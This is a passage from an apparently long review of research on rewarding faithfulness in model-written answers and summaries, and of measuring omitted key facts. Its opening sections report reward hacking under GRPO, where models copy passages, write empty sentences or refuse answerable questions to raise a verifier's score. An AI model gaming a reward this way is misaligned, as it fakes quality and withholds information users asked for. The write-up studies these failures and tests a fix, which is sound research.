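Pham and colleagues gave models a question and several retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a verifier classified as supported by the passages. They trained with GRPO on 3,689 questions, sampling eight answers to each. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, on ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers, such as names and dates, that appear in the model's text.

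| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Words copied | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 16.9% | 1.7% |
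| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9% | 21.5% | 6.1% |

Training with GRPO alone brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers shrank by four fifths and lost more than a third of the expected short answers. The share of answers with no sentence in the model's own words rose from 15.4% before training to 81.0% after it.

Pham and colleagues call copying, writing less and making sentences less informative "shortcuts", with refusal as the extreme case. For example, if the question is what the doctor prescribed for Ms Hale, the model could copy the sentence about doxycycline from her record. It could name the drug but omit the dose and duration. It could write "The doctor prescribed something for Ms Hale", which the question already implies, or it could reply that the record does not contain the answer. Copying differs from the other shortcuts because a copied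 sentence can still convey a key fact, but in the trained model's answers, copying came with severe shortening.

Copying raises the reward because a sentence taken from the passages rarely fails the check. Before training, the verifier rejected 4.2% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B had copied on ASQA and 15.3% of those it had written itself. Human labels on another collection of answers show a similar gap, of 1.9% against 12.2%, so the verifier's preference has a basis in fact. If ρ is the share of copied sentences in an answer, and s_c and s_a are the rates at which copied and self-written sentences pass, then

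reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

With Qwen's rates, the average reward is 0.85 for an answer with no copied sentences, 0.90 for one that is half copied and 0.96 for one that is entirely copied. The model can therefore raise its reward by copying more, without making the sentences it writes itself any more accurate.

Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, copied very little and instead earned a high reward by writing uninformative sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its answers averaged 7.6 words and earned a reward of 99.8, but its exact match score fell from 35.2 to 0.5. The same reward had led the other model to copy, so a developer who monitored only copying would have missed what happened to Llama.

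GRPO makes this worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so an empty sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely. Pham and colleagues checked this on answers from the untrained models. Among sentences in answers with a nonzero advantage, GRPO would have reinforced 75.5% of the well-supported sentences that a model had written itself, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

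### How the penalties moved the problem

When Pham and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, copying on ASQA stayed at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. By the same kind of formula as in the previous section, a reward 0.1 higher multiplies an answer's odds by about 12 at the optimum. They argue that a larger coefficient would reduce both the shortcuts and the gain in faithfulness, because under the formula anything that raises the reward becomes more likely, whatever the coefficient.

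The penalised runs covered four models and five sets of questions, and the shortcut again varied by model. The average refusal rate of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 5.3% to 43.9%. The two Llama models refused slightly less and copied more.

Many of these refusals were correct. A language model judge found that the passage did not answer the question in 79.0% of the refusals under the KL penalty and 85.4% of those by the untrained models. As with the unsupported details in XSum, the model had no basis for giving some of the content that appears to have been lost.

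The copy penalty is harder to defend. It subtracted a small amount from the reward in proportion to the share of copied words, just enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. With this penalty, Qwen3.5-9B declined to answer 64.5% of the ASQA questions. Its reward was still 92.0, which is possible only if the verifier accepted most of the refusals as supported statements. Across all models and question sets, 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were to questions that the passages at least partly answered.

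DPO changed the model in the same direction, but less. Pham and colleagues sampled answers from the untrained model and built pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher share of supported sentences. Training on these pairs increased copying to 53.4% and shortened answers to 55.7 words. They then kept only pairs whose copied shares differed by at most two percentage points and whose lengths differed by at most one sentence. Copying still rose, to 44.9%, and answers still shrank, to 59.7 words. Matching the number of sentences does not prevent a model from learning to write shorter sentences. Exact match fell by only 1.7 points in this run, but the reward also rose by only 3.3.

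### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues propose a different reward, Authored-Sentence Credit, which gives credit only to supported sentences that the model has written itself. It works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, and the program splits them into sentences.
2. A sentence receives no credit if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages.
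3. The verifier then checks the sentence against the question alone. If the question is enough to support it, the sentence is empty and receives no credit.
4. The verifier checks each remaining sentence against the passages and returns a probability p that they support it. The credit is 0 if p is 0.5 or less, and 1 − ln p / ln 0.5 otherwise. A p of 0.7 earns 0.49, a p of 0.9 earns 0.85 and certainty earns 1.
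5. The program subtracts the average credit of all the sentences in the eight answers and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a sentence receives the result as its advantage.

A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group, whatever else its answer contains. In one example from the paper, an answer contains a copied sentence, an empty one and a well-supported one. Ordinary GRPO gives all three an advantage of +0.5. The new method gives the well-supported sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

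Pham and colleagues compared Authored-Sentence Credit with the two penalties and with a simpler reward that also scores each sentence separately but does not test for copying or emptiness. All runs in this comparison kept the KL penalty. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, Authored-Sentence Credit reduced the unsupported share of self-written sentences by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training. Supported self-written sentences rose by a median of 46%. In every combination, models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit copied less, refused less and wrote fewer empty sentences than before training, while the simpler reward increased copying.

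Human annotators confirmed part of the improvement. Without knowing which model had written each sentence, they found 24.8% of the sentences Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, and the rest were ties. Ratings by two language models showed no overall difference in quality.

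Removing the tests one at a time shows that both are necessary. Without the copy test, the copied share of Qwen3.5-9B's answers rose from 22.2% to 33.3%. Without the emptiness test, the error rate on one set of expert questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The method has several limits. The copy test compares strings of words, so a close paraphrase passes it. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, and most versions were trained only once. The trained models also answered questions they should have declined. Where the original model had rightly refused, the judge favoured the trained model's answer in only 32.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. In summarisation, copying a dose or a legal condition word for word may be the safest choice, but the method does not reward it.

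More important for omission, the credit does not depend on whether a sentence conveys a key fact. Suppose a model includes Ms Hale's ramipril instruction and the verifier gives it a p of 0.7. Its credit is 0.49. If the average credit in the group is 0.8, training makes the instruction less likely, although it is supported and a doctor needs it. An easily verified remark about the roadworks could have a positive advantage. Training does not directly penalise leaving out the penicillin allergy, because only sentences that the model writes receive an advantage.

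### Counting lost key facts

Pham and colleagues took one measurement close to coverage. For the three question sets that come with reference answers, a language model split each reference answer into key points and checked which of them the trained models' answers conveyed.

| Training | Average reward | Key points conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 45.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.7 | 42.0% |
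| GRPO with copy penalty | 90.2 | 31.4% |
| Plain sentence reward | 92.2 | 45.1% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 90.6 | 46.8% |

With GRPO and the usual KL penalty, faithfulness rose by nine points and coverage fell by three. This is direct evidence of lost content, but the loss is modest, and correct refusals may account for some of it. The plain sentence reward raised faithfulness almost as much without reducing coverage. This is evidence that rewarding faithfulness need not cause omission, and it suggests that judging whole answers contributes to the problem. Pham and colleagues did not report coverage for GRPO without a penalty, the run that shortened answers most. Exact match is the best substitute for that run, and it fell much less than length did. The answers kept about 60% of the expected short answers in less than a fifth of the words.

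The table also shows that the number of supported sentences is a poor measure of coverage. Authored-Sentence Credit produced 46% more supported sentences at the median but conveyed only 1.8 points more of the reference answers' content. Amatya and colleagues found a related problem in closed-book answers. About two fifths of the long answers contained true claims that did not address the prompt, and the reward based on supported claims, with one added to the total, rose with the number of such claims.

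Within each study, the models shared a starting point and training data while the reward or penalty changed, so the comparisons show that a faithfulness reward can cause shortening, copying and refusal. For summaries, though, Roit and colleagues have only length, the ratings and the 60 flipped verdicts, and none of these measures the share of key facts lost.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) compares rewards for precision alone, coverage alone and the two combined. Training on precision alone raised precision and lowered coverage, while training on coverage alone did the reverse. The combined reward gave a better balance. This matches the theory's prediction, but the experiment measured topics, and a summary can mention the right topic and still make a false claim about it or omit the fact that mattered.

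In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google Gemma model to write clinical notes from Thai conversations between doctors and patients. One version used GRPO with a reward for word overlap with a reference note. The share of supported statements rose from 84.7% to 86.8%, but the notes included fewer of the clinically significant facts, such as diagnoses, treatments and drug allergies, down from 46.6% to 40.2%. Measuring only faithfulness would have missed this loss. Since the reward was not a faithfulness verifier, the run doesn't show that training with one would cause the same loss. When the researchers instead rewarded completeness and factual support together, with the same model, prompt and data, the notes included 70.3% of the significant facts.

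Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, also rewarded both faithfulness and coverage when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on clinical conversations. Precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%, so reinforcement learning on a verifier's verdicts can improve both at once. Neither clinical study trained a version on factual support alone, so neither shows how many key facts such a reward removes from a summary.

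## Experiments with preference optimisation and fine-tuning

Song and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a summariser on faithfulness alone, then counted the key facts in its summaries. Faithfulness rose from 86.4% to 94.2%, while coverage of key facts fell only from 58.3% to 57.7%. Other versions of the same model lost up to ten percentage points of coverage. The versions differed in how the researchers chose the training summaries and in whether the model learned from rejected summaries as well as good ones.

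Their paper first appeared in October 2024, and later researchers have mostly changed how the preference pairs are made. Some insert errors into good summaries, some have a model revise its own mistakes, and some rank a model's own outputs. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to pairs labelled by several factuality metrics. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) credits that approach with improving factual consistency. Few of these later studies measured coverage directly.

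### What a model learns from a pair

DPO compares how far training has moved the probabilities of two texts. Let Δ be the logarithm of the trained model's probability of writing a text, minus the logarithm of the starting model's. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β(Δ of the chosen text − Δ of the rejected text)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss shrinks as the chosen text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

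The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the opening words the two texts share cancel out. Suppose the chosen text is the good summary of Ms Hale's visit and the rejected text is the X-ray summary. They are identical up to "chest infection" and then differ only in the clause about the X-ray, so training acts mainly on that clause. If the chosen text is instead the no-allergy summary, the sentence about penicillin also appears only in the rejected text, so training makes both that sentence and the X-ray clause less likely.

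A rule based only on faithfulness allows both pairs. *SCOPE* (2025) includes such a prompt, which asks a judge to prefer the summary whose details can all be inferred from the conversation. Under that prompt, the no-allergy summary beats the X-ray summary and ties with the good one. *OpenGenAlign* (2025) uses a prompt that puts faithfulness first and coverage of the key points second. Under this prompt, the good summary beats the no-allergy summary, which still beats the X-ray summary. Coverage only breaks ties, so the preferred summary can still be the one with an omission whenever the fuller summary contains an error.

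Some preference pairs are built without judging the summaries for faithfulness or coverage. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024), the chosen summary comes from beam search, which looks for a highly probable text, and the rejected one comes from random sampling. The paper reports better faithfulness from these pairs than from human preferences. The effect of this training on coverage depends on what beam search leaves out.

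### Training on one score at a time

Song and colleagues had thirteen models, from older systems such as BART to GPT-4 Turbo, summarise 14,000 documents from seven collections, including news, government reports, medical papers and meetings. Llama 3 70B then checked every sentence of each summary against the document. It also checked whether the summary included each key fact from the human summary that accompanies the document, and noted which sentences conveyed it. The researchers used these results to calculate faithfulness, coverage and conciseness (the share of sentences that convey a key fact).

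One pair concerns a radio report on a visit to Washington by Asif Ali Zardari, then president of Pakistan. GPT-4 Turbo's summary scored 100% for faithfulness, 60% for coverage and 100% for conciseness, while Mistral 7B's scored 25%, 60% and 50%. With an average of 87%, GPT-4 Turbo's became the chosen summary, and Mistral 7B's, with 45%, became the rejected one. Both conveyed three of the five key facts, so this pair favours faithfulness and conciseness but not coverage. One of the two facts that GPT-4 Turbo missed, that officials described the visit as private, isn't in the transcript, so a faithful summary could not have conveyed it.

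For the single-score versions, the researchers applied the same selection rule to one score instead of the average. They trained Llama 3 8B on each set of pairs and tested it on 1,400 new documents. They also fine-tuned the model to imitate selected summaries, without using rejected ones.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
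| DPO on faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| DPO on coverage | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| DPO on conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| DPO on the average of the three scores | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the most faithful summaries | 90.3% | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the summaries with most coverage | 87.1% | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the summaries with the best average | 89.4% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
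| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 77.4% | 49.6% | 66.6% |

The documents have about seven key facts each, so after DPO on faithfulness the model omitted roughly one more key fact in every 25 summaries. Song and colleagues gave no margin of error, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

The rise in conciseness from 45.0% to 68.6% suggests that the summaries did change a good deal. If the number of sentences conveying a key fact stayed the same, the summaries lost about a third of their sentences. The model may instead have packed more key facts into each sentence. Either way, the share of sentences without a key fact fell. Because more than half of the original sentences had lacked one, the model could drop a lot of text and lose little coverage.

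The way the pairs were produced may also have limited the loss. A sentence that gets a key fact wrong lowers both faithfulness and coverage, as the ten-day course of doxycycline did in the clinic example. So when different models summarise the same document, the more faithful summary may also convey more key facts. This explanation is untested, because Song and colleagues did not report how chosen and rejected summaries in the faithfulness pairs differed in coverage or length.

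DPO on conciseness reduced coverage by nine points, fifteen times as much as DPO on faithfulness. Conciseness, like faithfulness, is a form of precision, but a true sentence lowers the conciseness score if it conveys no key fact. A one-sentence summary that conveys a single key fact scores 100%. Rewarding brevity along with faithfulness could therefore reduce coverage far more than rewarding faithfulness alone.

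Conversely, using coverage as the only target lowered faithfulness by 1.8 points. Song and colleagues also averaged the weights of the three single-score models. The merged model reached 90.2% for faithfulness and 60.8% for coverage. Both scores rose, but less than when the average score determined the pairs.

### Adding coverage to the preference

With preference pairs chosen on the average score, DPO raised faithfulness by 6.7 points and coverage by 3.1. Llama 3 70B both supplied the training scores and graded the results, so part of the improvement could reflect how that model scores summaries. When GPT-4o graded the same models, the gain in faithfulness shrank to 3.7 points, but the gain in coverage grew to 4.1.

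Human ratings agreed with the automated results. Three annotators checked each of 70 summaries per model, using human-written key facts. Faithfulness rose from 90.2% to 98.0% and coverage from 63.6% to 69.7%. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter model on both measures. Neither GPT-4o nor the annotators graded the single-score versions, so only the original judge's scores support the finding that faithfulness training caused a loss of 0.6 points.

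Including coverage in the score did not always help. In another version, Llama 3 70B rated each summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, and the average rating determined which summary in each pair was chosen and which was rejected. Faithfulness rose to 88.9%, but coverage stayed at 58.1%. The ratings had mostly separated new systems from old ones, with large language models writing about 95% of the chosen summaries and older systems writing 81% of the rejected ones. Llama 3's summaries already resembled the chosen ones, so it had little to learn from these pairs. Scores based on sentences and key facts produced a more useful mixture, in which older systems wrote 19% of the chosen summaries and 31% of the rejected ones.

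The model's coverage rose to 61.3% after 13,000 of these finer pairs and only to 61.4% after 92,000. Most of the later improvement was in conciseness.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. KTO, which labels each output as good or bad instead of comparing outputs, used the same average scores. It raised conciseness to 78.8% and coverage slightly, to 59.3%, but lowered faithfulness to 80.9%. Song and colleagues suggest that a method without comparisons tends to concentrate on the weakest score, which here was conciseness. Developers still need to check each score, because the average can rise while one of them falls.

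In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) also counted coverage when choosing which summaries the model should learn to prefer. The task was to write a one-sentence summary of the left-wing or right-wing view in a set of political articles. Llama 3.1 8B wrote several candidates for each set, and Qwen2.5 14B scored them for coverage and faithfulness. The researchers then used DPO to train Llama to prefer the higher-scoring candidates, and repeated the cycle as the model improved.

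Four politics students compared the key points in the articles with those in 75 summaries per method:

| Method | Key points conveyed | Key points omitted | Unsupported points | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 | 40.8 |
| Highest-scoring of nine candidates | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 | 37.1 |
| DPO | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 | 42.9 |

The trained model omitted and invented fewer points, with almost no change in length. It also copied less, with extractive overlap falling from 72% to 66%. Picking the best of nine candidates increased coverage and made the summaries shorter, so a one-sentence summary can convey more without using more words.

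Coverage counted twice in this study's preference pairs, because the prompt for the faithfulness score also told the judge to consider whether the summary left out major arguments. Ri and colleagues had tested the judges on 370 summaries with known true scores, and Qwen's "faithfulness" ratings correlated more strongly with coverage (0.70) than with faithfulness (0.62). The experiment is good evidence that DPO can improve both qualities when the pairs favour both. The study didn't train a model on faithfulness alone, so it doesn't show how much coverage such a model would have lost.

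### Fine-tuning on faithful summaries

Fine-tuning on the most faithful of the 13 summaries of each document raised faithfulness less than DPO did, and lowered coverage by 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 for DPO. Selection may explain part of this loss, because the most faithful summary of a document will often be short, and a model trained to imitate it learns to be brief as well as accurate.

Fine-tuning on the summaries with the best average score lowered coverage by 3.2 points, even though coverage counted towards that average. Coverage rose, by 1.4 points, only when summaries were selected on coverage alone. DPO used the same collection of summaries and did better on every score, perhaps because comparing a chosen summary with a rejected one helps to isolate what made the chosen one good.

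Fine-tuned models also copied more. Song and colleagues found that the share of a summary's words and phrases absent from the document fell from 70% to 56% after fine-tuning on the most faithful summaries, while DPO on the average score left it almost unchanged. They attribute the drop to the use of a single target summary for each document.

Researchers had noticed the link between faithfulness and copying well before these experiments. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) divided news headlines into four groups by extractive overlap and trained a BART model on each. The models' own overlap rose from 50% for the group with the least copying to 87% for the group with the most, and the share of their headlines that human evaluators judged faithful rose from 72% to 89%. The researchers had done nothing else to improve faithfulness. They then tested two earlier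 methods for reducing errors and found that most of the improvement came from extra copying. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation* (2023) also reports that reducing hallucinations encouraged models to copy passages. A model can therefore score well on faithfulness by copying text as well as by omitting information.

Huang and colleagues trained models on both faithful and unfaithful summaries, penalising the words that GPT-4o had marked as unsupported. Their baseline learned only from summaries with no marked words. For Llama 3.1 8B on messenger conversations, the penalty raised the average consistency rating given by GPT-4o from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the rating rose from 4.04 to 4.17.

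Penalising individual words should protect the supported parts of a flawed summary better than rejecting the whole text. But the penalty only makes the marked words less likely, and the model can avoid them either by correcting the statement or by leaving it out.

In one example from the paper, Pam tells Robert that she has no time to collect balloons for a birthday because she has to shop, cook and clean. Robert offers to fetch them and asks her to text him the shop's address. The baseline summary includes Pam's reason but wrongly says that Robert provides the address. The summary from the model trained with the penalty correctly says that Robert asked for the address, but leaves out why Pam needed help. Another method in the paper, which subtracts the weight changes learned from unfaithful summaries, produced a summary that mentions the chores but wrongly says that Pam wanted Robert to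 help with them.

One example doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers evaluated their models with three faithfulness metrics but did not measure coverage, so the gains in faithfulness could have come with more omissions or fewer.

### Pairs made by editing

A developer can create a preference pair by altering one summary to make the other, rather than collecting summaries that happen to differ. Lakara and colleagues make the rejected summary by inserting errors into a good one, so they don't delete anything to make the chosen summary. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, and GPT-4o rated the completeness of each output from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the source and a human summary.

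| Model size | Completeness: untrained | Fine-tuned | DPO | Faithfulness: untrained | Fine-tuned | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.57 | 2.54 | 2.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 3.30 | 3.52 | 3.43 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 3.30 | 3.79 | 3.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO raised faithfulness at every model size, and the only drop in completeness was 0.02, far smaller than the variation between runs. Completeness rose substantially at 7 billion parameters, but ordinary fine-tuning produced almost exactly the same gain, so the gain was not due to preference optimisation. The model probably learned to write more complete summaries from the good summaries in the training data.

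The faithfulness score depended on the type of error inserted into the rejected summaries. For the smallest model, replacing names and other entities with false ones produced a score of 0.71, no better than the untrained model's. Rewriting one sentence as well, to include unsupported information, raised the score to 0.77, but rewriting at least half of the sentences brought it back to 0.71. The researchers think that when the chosen and rejected summaries are very different, the model learns the style of the chosen one instead of its faithfulness. The rewriting prompt also invited extra details, so the rejected summaries were probably longer than the chosen ones.

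Lakara and colleagues found that longer summaries tended to be less faithful, and that very short ones could score well while being of little use. They therefore compared models by a "balanced score", the average of faithfulness and completeness. They did not use this score in training, and they chose which version of each model to keep by faithfulness alone.

The balanced score also penalises omission fairly lightly. The published figures fit a formula that divides the completeness rating by five, so the lowest rating still counts as 0.2. A summary with perfect faithfulness and the lowest completeness would score 0.60, almost as high as the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model's 0.62.

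Training on inserted errors does not guarantee good results on other kinds of document. Song and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on SynFacEdit, an earlier set of 5,000 clinical pairs whose rejected summaries are altered versions of good ones. On their general test documents, coverage fell from 58.3% to 52.0%. Faithfulness also fell, to about 79%, judging by the average score they report. They suggest that the causes were the small number of pairs and the clinical subject. The number of pairs can't be the only cause, since training on 5,000 of their own pairs raised coverage to 60.6%.

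Editing can also produce the chosen summary, by repairing a flawed one. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had models turn hospital notes into summaries for patients. A detector marked possible errors and the model revised its text, repeating this cycle until the detector found no more errors or the cycle reached a fixed limit. The final version became the chosen summary and the original became the rejected one.

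The model was prompted to remove or correct unsupported statements, look for missing symptoms, procedures, medications and test results, and add any important ones. A revised summary could therefore be fuller than the original, not just the original with the marked text deleted.

Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in the summaries of the untrained Llama 3.1 8B and 15 after DPO. The breakdown by type shows where the improvement came from:

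| Type of hallucination | Untrained | Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 21 | 50 | 7 |
| Contradiction of the notes | 8 | 7 | 8 |

DPO removed two thirds of the unsupported additions but none of the statements that contradicted the notes. Removing unsupported additions doesn't remove key facts, so the summaries could still include all of them. There is also no sign of indiscriminate shortening, which should have removed some contradictions too.

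Seethakantha and colleagues had clinicians rate summaries for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance, but did not measure completeness. Relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, but a summary can be entirely relevant and still leave out a drug allergy. The hallucination counts are also not adjusted for length, and a shorter summary contains fewer statements that could be wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that hallucinations fell, but it provides little evidence about whether omissions rose or fell.

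### What decides whether coverage falls

Including coverage in the criteria for choosing the preferred summary is the best-supported protection against omission in these experiments. It worked with DPO in two very different tasks. It requires a score that distinguishes full summaries from thin ones, and the results for fine-tuning on the summaries with the best average scores suggest that the same coverage score may not protect against omission under another training method.

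If coverage doesn't influence the preference, how much the model learns to omit depends on the other differences between the chosen and rejected texts. It is less likely to learn omission from pairs with similar content. When Pham and colleagues matched their question-answering pairs for copying and number of sentences, the answers lost less content, but faithfulness also improved less. Matching length alone is a weaker safeguard, because minor details can take the place of important content.

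Deletion is likely to carry the greatest risk. If a developer makes each chosen summary by removing the sentences that a detector has flagged from the rejected one, every false alarm trains the model to omit a supported fact. A correct flag can have the same effect when the sentence contains a key fact with one wrong detail. If a summary gives Ms Hale's doxycycline course as ten days instead of seven, deletion removes the whole prescription, while correction changes only the duration.

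None of these summarisation studies isolated the effect of deletion. A direct test would create two sets of chosen texts from the same flawed summaries, one by deleting the errors and the other by correcting them. Training the same model separately on each set and comparing the number of key facts in its summaries would show how much the deletions reduced coverage.

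## Measuring what a summary leaves out

Counting omissions requires judging which pieces of information belong in the summary and whether the summary conveys each one. Measures of omission differ mainly in who or what makes these two judgements.

### Counting key facts

*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) describes the Pyramid method, in which several people summarise the same documents. Annotators then divide the content of these summaries into units no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. For example, four people summarised articles about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three gave the year of the indictment, so that unit has a weight of 3. The units form a pyramid when sorted by weight, with a few at the top that everyone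 included and many at the bottom that only one person included.

The score of a new summary is

total weight of its units ÷ highest total weight possible with the same number of units.

Suppose four doctors had summarised Ms Hale's visit. All four included the diagnosis, the allergy and the doxycycline prescription, three included the symptoms and the ramipril instruction, and two included the blood pressure, the blood test and the return visit. Each unit's weight is the number of doctors who included it, so the eight weights add up to 24. The summary that omits the allergy contains seven units with a total weight of 20. The seven heaviest units total 22, so it scores 0.91. A summary that left out only the blood test would score 1.0, and so would one that gave only the diagnosis.

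The score therefore shows whether a summary's space went to the right facts, but not how many facts it contained. This was no problem for Nenkova and Passonneau, whose summaries were all about 100 words long, but the score would not reveal that a model had learned to include fewer facts. Dividing by the full 24 every time corrects this and gives the three summaries scores of 0.83, 0.92 and 0.17.

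Nenkova and Passonneau found that a summary's score depends heavily on who wrote the human summaries it is compared with. When they used only one human summary as the standard, the score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on which one they chose. They needed at least five for a reliable ranking. One summary about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three human summaries but 0.52 against nine, because facts it had missed turned out to be ones that most people included.

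Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, gave the annotators' work to a language model, which needs only one human summary as a reference:

1. The model splits the reference summary into at most 16 key facts, each a short sentence. A user can also supply a list that people have written.
2. The model reads the new summary and the list, but not the source. For each key fact, it decides whether the summary implies it and gives the numbers of the sentences that do.
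3. A program calculates two scores:

completeness = key facts matched ÷ all key facts

conciseness = sentences that match a key fact ÷ all sentences

Completeness is the same as coverage. For Ms Hale's visit, correct matching would give these results:

| Key fact | Good summary | No-allergy summary |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Sentence 1 | Sentence 1 |
| Diagnosis | Sentence 1 | Sentence 1 |
| Penicillin allergy | Sentence 2 | None |
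| Doxycycline prescription | Sentence 3 | Sentence 2 |
| Blood pressure | Sentence 4 | Sentence 3 |
| Ramipril instruction | Sentence 4 | Sentence 3 |
| Blood test | Sentence 5 | Sentence 4 |
| Return visit | Sentence 5 | Sentence 4 |
| **Completeness** | 8 of 8 (100%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| **Conciseness** | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The matching identifies which fact is missing, which an overall rating would not do. The researchers tested FineSurE on 2,500 news summaries by 25 systems. With GPT-4 Turbo as the matcher and human-written key facts, its completeness scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human scores. The correlation fell to 0.57 with key facts extracted by GPT-4, although both sets of facts came from the same reference summaries. How a text is divided into facts therefore affects the result. Llama 3 70B, the judge in the previous section's DPO experiments, did best of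 the ten models tested, with a correlation of 0.76 when it used the human-written key facts.

Average scores were more reliable than individual ones. When Song and colleagues ranked the 25 systems by average completeness, their ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.95 using human key facts and 0.91 using extracted ones. A developer can therefore trust the measure more for comparing two models over many documents than for approving a single summary.

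### Who decides which facts are key

A list of key facts taken from a reference summary has the same faults as the summary. If the reference contains a statement that the source doesn't support, that statement becomes a key fact, and a faithful summary loses marks for leaving it out. This would be common with XSum, whose references often go beyond their articles. A fact missing from the reference is harder to notice. If the writer of the reference for Ms Hale's visit had forgotten the allergy, the list would have seven facts, and the summary that omits the allergy would score 100%.

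*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) drew its lists of key facts from the sources instead. GPT-4 Turbo proposed the facts, and three other models voted on which to keep. Human annotators then checked whether each remaining fact was correct, relevant and important, and kept 2,509 of 2,673. This removes unsupported facts, but the annotators judged only the facts they were given, so any fact that GPT-4 Turbo had overlooked stayed off the list.

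People also disagree about whether a summary conveys a fact. Lee and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement score of 0.80 for how-to articles but only 0.41 for medical papers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A small difference in coverage between two summaries of a medical paper may therefore reflect which annotators judged them.

Automatic extraction can leave out part of a fact. In *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators examined 451 facts that an existing tool had extracted from model answers and found that 12.68% were incomplete. A missing condition is especially harmful when the facts are used to measure omission. If the list for Ms Hale's visit said only "halve the ramipril", a summary without the blood-pressure threshold would match it perfectly.

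In hospitals, the summaries that clinicians have written for decades offer another guide to what is important. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used records of 5,000 hospital stays. GPT-5-mini labelled each of 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the clinician's summary stated its content, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A smaller model then learned to predict from a patient's notes which sentences a clinician would include. To check a new summary, the smaller model selects the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include, and a language model looks for each one in the summary. Any it doesn't find are possible omissions.

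For each of 25 stays, two doctors reviewed up to ten possible omissions from each of two methods, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from Lin and colleagues' method, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5-mini judged importance directly. This is good evidence that past summaries help identify what matters, although confirmation by one doctor out of two is a lenient standard. Because Lin and colleagues' method learns from what clinicians usually include, it will tend to miss important information that they regularly leave out.

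### Weighting facts by importance

To give important facts more weight, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, had a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. They rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1 and added the two to get the fact's importance. The score is then

weighted recall = total importance of the facts conveyed ÷ total importance of all the facts.

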